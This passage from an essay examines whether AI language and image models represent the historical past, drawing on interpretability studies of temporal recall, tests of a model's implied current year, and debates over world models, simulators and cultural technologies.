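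This is good evidence that a transformer can learn a more orderly account of orbits than the first study found. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes and used a simpler set of orbits. They showed that the force can be read from the second model, but not that the model uses it to compute the next position. Both teams also had to choose in advance which quantities to look for, and a test for Newton's law alone would have missed the ellipses.

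### How a year in the prompt changes the answer

Recent work gives better evidence that language models use dates. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identified a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that help models recall facts tied to a particular time. Switching off one or two of these heads changed average scores by less than one percentage point on facts that don't depend on time.

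*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, November 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the year in a prompt affects which fact a model recalls. The researchers gave four models prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. While a model processed the 2020 prompt, they replaced its activations at the end of Ronaldo's name with those from the 2010 prompt. In such tests, the score of the earlier answer rose, the score of the later answer fell, and the scores of answers that were correct for other years hardly changed.

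By the time the model has read the name, its representation of Ronaldo already depends on the year. Niwa and colleagues found a second route, in which information about the year passes directly to the last word of the prompt. The effects of blocking each route separately added up almost exactly to the effect of blocking both. The model relied more on the first route for questions about who held an office and more on the second for questions about sports teams.

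Niwa and colleagues tested whether the year simply adds a general "2010" signal. They estimated that signal from other people and organisations and added it to the representation of the person in the question, which produced at most about a quarter of the year's effect. Most of the change was specific to the person, as if the year indicated a stage of Ronaldo's career more than a point on a timeline shared by all subjects. A shared timeline could still exist in earlier layers, before the model combines the year with the name. But if models mostly represent dates separately for each subject, a model could easily name the right president for 1849 and still describe the wrong kind of lamp for that year.

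That last step is my extrapolation. The questions covered only 2010 to 2020, the models were fairly small, and the researchers studied only questions the models had answered correctly.

Language models may also represent the distant past less precisely than recent decades. According to *The Other Mind* (2025), models first encode a year as a number and then, in deeper layers, by its distance from a reference time on a logarithmic scale. If the reference were 2025, 1990 and 2000 would be nearly eight times as far apart on this scale as 1790 and 1800.

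In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to shift a whole model into an earlier period. They measured the average difference between the model's activations for that period's language and for modern language, then added it to the activations while the model wrote. When steered towards the English of 1500 to 1700, one model wrote, "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". But even with the method that worked best for each of the four models, between 19% and 30% of the people and things named in the output came from after the chosen period.

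An and colleagues also removed the part of the signal most closely tied to old-fashioned style. For the oldest period, this let in more knowledge from later times, so the archaic style had been helping to keep it out. Because the signals came partly from asking the models to play someone from each period, they may reflect how the models portray the past. The study counts everything after 1700 as modern, so it can't show whether the method would separate 1849 from today.

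### The current year

The compression test can be adapted to history. "California in 1849" and "California in the year after the discovery at Sutter's Mill" describe the same time and place, so a coherent model should continue both in compatible ways. None of these studies included that test, but *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar one about the present.

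Researchers measured which year a language model treats as the present in two ways. They asked the model directly, and they also had it continue the phrase "In 1960 there", with various years in place of 1960, and checked whether it was more likely to use "was" or "were" than "is", "are" or "will". The model's implied present was the first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely. Across 13 models without conversational training, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

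Swapping a single dimension of the activations in one model, OLMo2-7B, between two prompts with different years changed the tense to match, which showed that the model uses the year in the prompt to choose the tense. The same swap often worked in early layers with four-digit numbers that weren't years, so the model may partly be using the size of the number. Van Adrichem and colleagues found no consistent mechanism for the year that the model states when asked. The parts of the network that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

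They then gave a smaller version of the model prompts stating that the current year was each year from 1900 to 2250. After training with such prompts, it gave the stated year correctly 94.6% of the time. Its grammar matched that year only 1.7% of the time and always implied a present between 2019 and 2030. When told that the year was 1913, the model would usually give that year if asked, but would still treat 1950 as the past.

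Further training on text with shifted dates didn't reliably fix this. A model trained to treat 1988 as the current year gave that year when asked, but its grammar still implied 2020. Editing the weights directly could change either the year the model stated or the year its grammar implied, but no edit changed both.

Larger models sometimes did better. Qwen3.5-27B stated the new year correctly every time, and its grammar matched that year 53% of the time, compared with 1% for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The test may also be a little unfair, because a model could treat "In 1950 there" as an ordinary sentence to complete rather than something a person in 1913 would write. Asking the model to write as that person might shift the tense more.

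## What an error about the past can and cannot show

A model that gives the year as 1913 but writes as if 1950 were over has made a mistake, and people can draw opposite conclusions from mistakes like this. Two arguments lie behind much of the disagreement. The *argument from error* goes as follows:

1. A model with an accurate world model of the 18th century would not put headphones in it.
2. Some image models put headphones in it.
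3. Therefore, those models lack an accurate world model of the 18th century.

The *argument from prediction* begins with what models do well:

1. To predict data well, a model has to model the process that produced the data.
2. Generative models predict their data well.
3. Therefore, they have a model of the world.

The conclusion of the argument from error follows from its premises, but the first premise is doubtful because a mistake can have causes other than ignorance. The argument from prediction has a gap because its first premise is about the process that produced the data, while its conclusion is about the world.

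### Four sources of error

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. A student who knows the material may panic and fail an exam, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that researchers warn that a language model's good score may not reflect a real ability, but seldom that a model may have an ability despite a bad score.

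An error about the past can come from at least four sources. One is a lack of knowledge, as the argument from error assumes. This probably explains why models rarely flagged traffic cones in old photographs.

The model may also have knowledge that the prompt did not call on. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model filling the gap in a sentence about lamps made from glow sticks, whose maker needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few steps of computation the model favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured "glow sticks". In another case, a network had learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its results. The headphones may have a similar cause, if "listening to music" outweighs a date that the model has learned.

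A third source of error is training to please viewers. Few people who rate images have studied 1849, so they may prefer images that look like a good western. Text has the same problem. *From Archives to Algorithms* (Skarpelis, 2026) discusses a Khan Academy chatbot that plays the abolitionist Harriet Tubman for students. Critics objected that it modernised Tubman's language and outlook to make them accessible. The underlying model might have written something closer to the 19th century if its makers had wanted that.

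Finally, the request may be ambiguous. "Historical footage of California during the gold rush" could mean a scene from a film, a re-enactment for a documentary, or what a camera would have recorded in 1849. A clip that looks like a western is a mistake only under the last reading. In *The Myth of Culturally Agnostic AI Models*, Cetinić (2022) gave two image models the prompt "Starry night", and neither result was wrong. Stable Diffusion reproduced features of Van Gogh's painting, while DALL·E 2 produced a more literal image.

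Ambiguous prompts and training to please users are poor explanations for a model giving an 18th-century listener headphones, because nobody who asks for such a listener wants headphones. They explain a clean, sunny mining town much better.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the sensible rule that a failed task need not rule out an ability if we have a plausible explanation for the failure that is better than a lack of that ability. But such explanations are easy to invent, and someone who accepts all of them can never find out that a model lacks an ability. An explanation should therefore have consequences that we can check.

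Explanations that excuse an error also help only with some meanings of "world model". If a model's activations encode when headphones were invented, but it draws them in 1750 anyway, it may still have a world model in the weak sense. The strong sense also requires its output to depend on that date. A model that often draws headphones in 18th-century rooms fails that requirement for those rooms. A single error shows little, since historians make them too, but when errors are frequent, the argument from error is stronger against a world model in the strong sense than its critics suggest.

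Comparisons with people can also be unfair. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice that the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. An illustrator working for a museum likewise gets reference books and a curator's corrections, while the image models in HistVis got one short sentence and no chance to revise.

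*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking for a model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to text, and for its performance in its answers to prompts. A researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" is better than "Every child have studied", or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing the probabilities often gives better results, because judging sentences is an extra task. A historical version could compare the probabilities of "The miner lit a candle" and "The miner switched on a lamp" after a passage set in 1849.

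A model's probabilities also reflect more than its competence, because its preference for modern style can outweigh the content of an answer, as it did in Chronologic.

### What good prediction requires

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the argument from prediction in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever argued that a model can become good at next-token prediction only by coming to "understand the underlying reality" behind the text. Text comes from people, so in his view a model could deduce their thoughts and feelings from it.

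Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made this intuition testable in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Their example is a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats these steps forever. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to infer which step comes next.

Suppose the first digit is a 1. It is the fixed 1 with a probability of 2/3 and the random digit with a probability of 1/3. The next digit will be random in the first case and 0 in the second, so the probability of a 0 is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/3. If the next digit is another 1, it must be the random digit, so a 0 will follow.

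The best possible predictor keeps a set of probabilities like these, called a *belief state*, and updates it after every digit. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two more complicated processes and found that a linear probe could read the correct belief states from the activations. One process had 36 belief states, and the network still represented them differently even though many gave the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-digit predictions much less closely (0.31). *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same structure in recurrent networks, an older design.

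So training on prediction can lead a network to track things that aren't explicit in its data. The experiments used tiny artificial worlds and linear probes, and their results are evidence for a world model in the weak sense. Training on prediction also doesn't guarantee that a network finds the law a scientist would look for. The model Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted them almost perfectly but still got the forces wrong.

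A larger problem for claims about history is which process the model has to track. In the experiments by Shai and colleagues, the process that produces the digits is the whole world. A picture captioned "gold rush town, 1849" usually comes from a film studio, an illustrator or a games company. Let *w* be what the real towns were like, *d* what a designer decided to build or draw, and *x* the resulting picture. For such pictures,

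*P*(*x* | *d*, *w*) = *P*(*x* | *d*).

Once a model has inferred *d*, also inferring *w* does not improve its predictions. Inferring the film's genre, budget and decade of production helps far more, because a western from 1955 looks different from one made in 1975. For these pictures, the argument from prediction gives us reason to expect an excellent model of how people depict the gold rush, which is not the same as a model of California in 1849.

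Supporters of the argument can reasonably reply that designers consult records, so *d* depends partly on *w*, and that some data reaches the model without passing through a designer. Miners wrote letters, and historians have written books that dispute the westerns. To predict how a sentence continues after "Unlike the towns in westerns, real mining camps", a language model has to distinguish real camps from the towns in westerns. We should therefore expect a system that learned from archives and scholarship to have a better model of the past than one that learned mostly from captioned pictures.

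The reply works only where such records exist. If every picture of a village in the year 900 is a modern illustration, and no text describes the place, two models that represent the real village quite differently could predict the illustrations equally well. More training on the illustrations would never favour the accurate one.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The four sources of error have different consequences, so researchers can try to tell them apart. The table shows what we would expect from each source after a model makes an error in a scene from the past. A model that has learned only depictions falls under missing knowledge.

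| Test | Missing knowledge | Unused knowledge | Training to please viewers | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to find its own error | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it | May defend it as one reading of the request |
| Change only the date | Error stays where the model knows no difference between the dates | Other details change correctly, but the error may stay | Same attractive look at every date | Error disappears at dates that leave only one reading |
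| Ask for the scene "as it was", then "as films show it" | Error in both | Error less common in "as it was" | Both look equally polished | Error only in "as films show it" |
| Retrain on different sources | Error disappears if the sources contain the missing fact | Little change | Little change until the ratings change | Little change until the request changes |

Researchers have already run parts of this programme. In Chronologic, models usually rejected their own weak answers, which suggests they had knowledge they hadn't used, but seeing the real answer alongside gave them a hint. HistVis changed only the period in each prompt, whereas the shuffled contexts in Chronologic changed the date along with the rest of the description. Comparing Talkie with its modern twin comes closest to retraining a model on different sources. No published study appears to have compared "as it was" with "as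 films show it".

None of these tests is decisive alone, but we can calculate how far a result should change our minds. Suppose a model that can both draw and read images has put headphones on an 18th-century listener. Someone then asks it, without a hint, whether anything in the picture doesn't belong. If *e* is an explanation, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*e* | spots them) = *P*(*e*) × *P*(spots them | *e*) / *P*(spots them).

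All the numbers in the second and third columns are invented, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance that the model spots the headphones | Probability if it spots them | Probability if it misses them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 40% | 10% | 7% | 78% |
| Unused knowledge | 45% | 90% | 75% | 10% |
| Training to please viewers | 5% | 90% | 8% | 1% |
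| Ambiguous request | 10% | 50% | 9% | 11% |

If the model spots the headphones, the probability that missing knowledge explains the error falls from 40% to 7%. The test doesn't distinguish unused knowledge from training to please viewers, so the odds between them stay at nine to one. The result also depends on the wording of the question. A leading question such as "Which modern device is in this picture?" might let a model that lacks the knowledge find the headphones 60% of the time. The probability of missing knowledge would then fall only to 32%.

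The request for a scene "as it was" bears most directly on the argument from prediction. In another invented case, a model of depictions shows a finished wooden street in 79% of its images, as in the earlier example, while a model that has also learned from the records shows one in 20%. The rest of each model's images show tents. One image of tents therefore favours the second model by 80 to 21, or nearly four to one, and one image of a wooden street favours the first by about the same amount. Five images of tents in a row would favour the second by about 800 to one, so a dozen images provide much stronger evidence than one striking clip.

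This request needs careful wording because "as it really was" can also describe a style. Directors have long made muddy, gloomy westerns that are meant to look more truthful than older ones, and a model that has learned only how the past is depicted could copy that look. Researchers should therefore compare the images with records, for instance by counting tents, and not only check that the two requests produce different pictures.

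Rare dates such as 1847 are especially useful because Vafa and colleagues argue that how a model extrapolates from little information shows what it has learned. If a model draws California in 1847 with a ranch and no miners, it could not easily have done so by copying the nearest captions. A coherence test could then check whether the model's text and images agree about that year.

### Cultural technologies, simulators and role players

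How people interpret an error also depends on what they think a model is. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a large model condenses what people have written, drawn and filmed. Both lose detail. On this view, a wrong picture of 1849 is a flaw in a summary of other people's work, and it was a mistake to expect a firsthand account.

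Cosma Shalizi, who co-wrote that paper, develops the idea in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He writes that large models have learned "nearly all of the formulas, templates, tropes and stereotypes" of the cultures they draw on. They can respond to a new prompt because they treat similar contexts alike, which also means that they ignore some differences. This causes errors when an ignored difference matters, such as the one between 1847 and 1849.

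In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi write that training a model to do well on average makes it worse in rare situations, often with no sign to the user. The low scores on the Chuuk Islands fit this account, though the difficulty of the questions may also explain them.

The cultural-technology view is right about where a model's knowledge of the past comes from, but it doesn't establish what training builds from that material. Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves, yet it formed an internal representation of the board. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a strategy unlike the human one can't amount to real competence. If a model describes 1849 accurately by combining information from thousands of letters, it could fairly be said to have a model of 1849, even though it has never observed the world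 directly.

Farrell and colleagues also wrote in March 2025 that large models "simply sample and generate text and images". This description fits poorly with systems that look up sources and check dates before they answer. Farrell and colleagues do accept that an artificial system could in principle seek the truth as people do.

The essay *Simulators* (2022), by a writer who uses the name janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, so the failure isn't evidence of a limit in the laws. Similarly, janus argues, each text is one run of a general rule, and another prompt may produce a character who knows more. Training rewards a model for being realistic, and a realistic simulation of the past sometimes has to make errors. A good simulation of a miner in 1849 should repeat the false rumours that miners believed,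 but it shouldn't include headphones.

The comparison makes it too easy to blame every error on the prompt. One bad picture may come from an unlucky prompt, but error rates over thousands of prompts are evidence about the rule. The main difficulty with the essay's view, which the essay itself raises, is that text leaves out much of what caused it. If the training data are a biased sample, many different "laws of physics" may fit them equally well but give different predictions outside them. For example, a simulator that learned about 1849 from westerns would learn how events unfold in westerns, which may differ from how they unfolded in 1849.

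Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They imagine a model that finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and names France, the 2018 winner, as the champion. It is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. They propose regenerating the answer many times. If the false answers vary widely, the model is making things up, and if they agree, it probably has wrong information in its weights.

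These errors also show how few of a simulated character's details are set before someone asks about them. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object has usually not chosen one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, a simulated miner asked about his father's trade might answer "cooper" in one run and "farmer" in the next. Historians who interview him are therefore sampling from a range of possible miners, and that range narrows as the conversation goes on.

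Janus rejects the word "roleplayer" because it implies someone behind the character who wants to play it. Shanahan and colleagues don't assume such a person either, so the disagreement is mostly about words. They concede a more serious limit, which is that their account concerns models before any fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They write that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may break down after such training, which nearly every commercial chatbot has had.

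Cetinić takes a view close to that of Farrell and colleagues, describing an image model as a set of "synchronic assemblages of cultural snapshots", meaning associations between words and pictures at the time the data was collected. A daguerreotype from 1850 and a film still from 1950 both enter the model as parts of the present-day internet. "Synchronic" is slightly too strong, since image models have learned roughly when photographs changed from monochrome to colour.

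Cetinić adds that the developers' choices form a second layer of culture. OpenAI removed pictures that appeared many times in DALL·E 2's data, which weakened links such as the one between "Starry night" and Van Gogh. For the prompt "Songs of faith and devotion", Stable Diffusion produced mostly Christian imagery and DALL·E 2 mostly eastern imagery. Cetinić suspects that OpenAI tried to correct a western bias and reversed it. A few hand-picked pictures can't confirm this, but Google's tuning of Gemini later had a similar effect.

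Cetinić would keep many of these biases, because they make the models useful for studying culture. Skarpelis notes that a contradiction in the record of an old trial may reveal something the court tried to suppress, because real people spoke at the trial. An oddity in a model's output has no such speaker behind it and comes from "model limits, training distributions, or optimization failures". Headphones in a generated image of an 18th-century drawing room may therefore be good evidence of how people caption photographs today, but not of how anyone listened to music in 1750.
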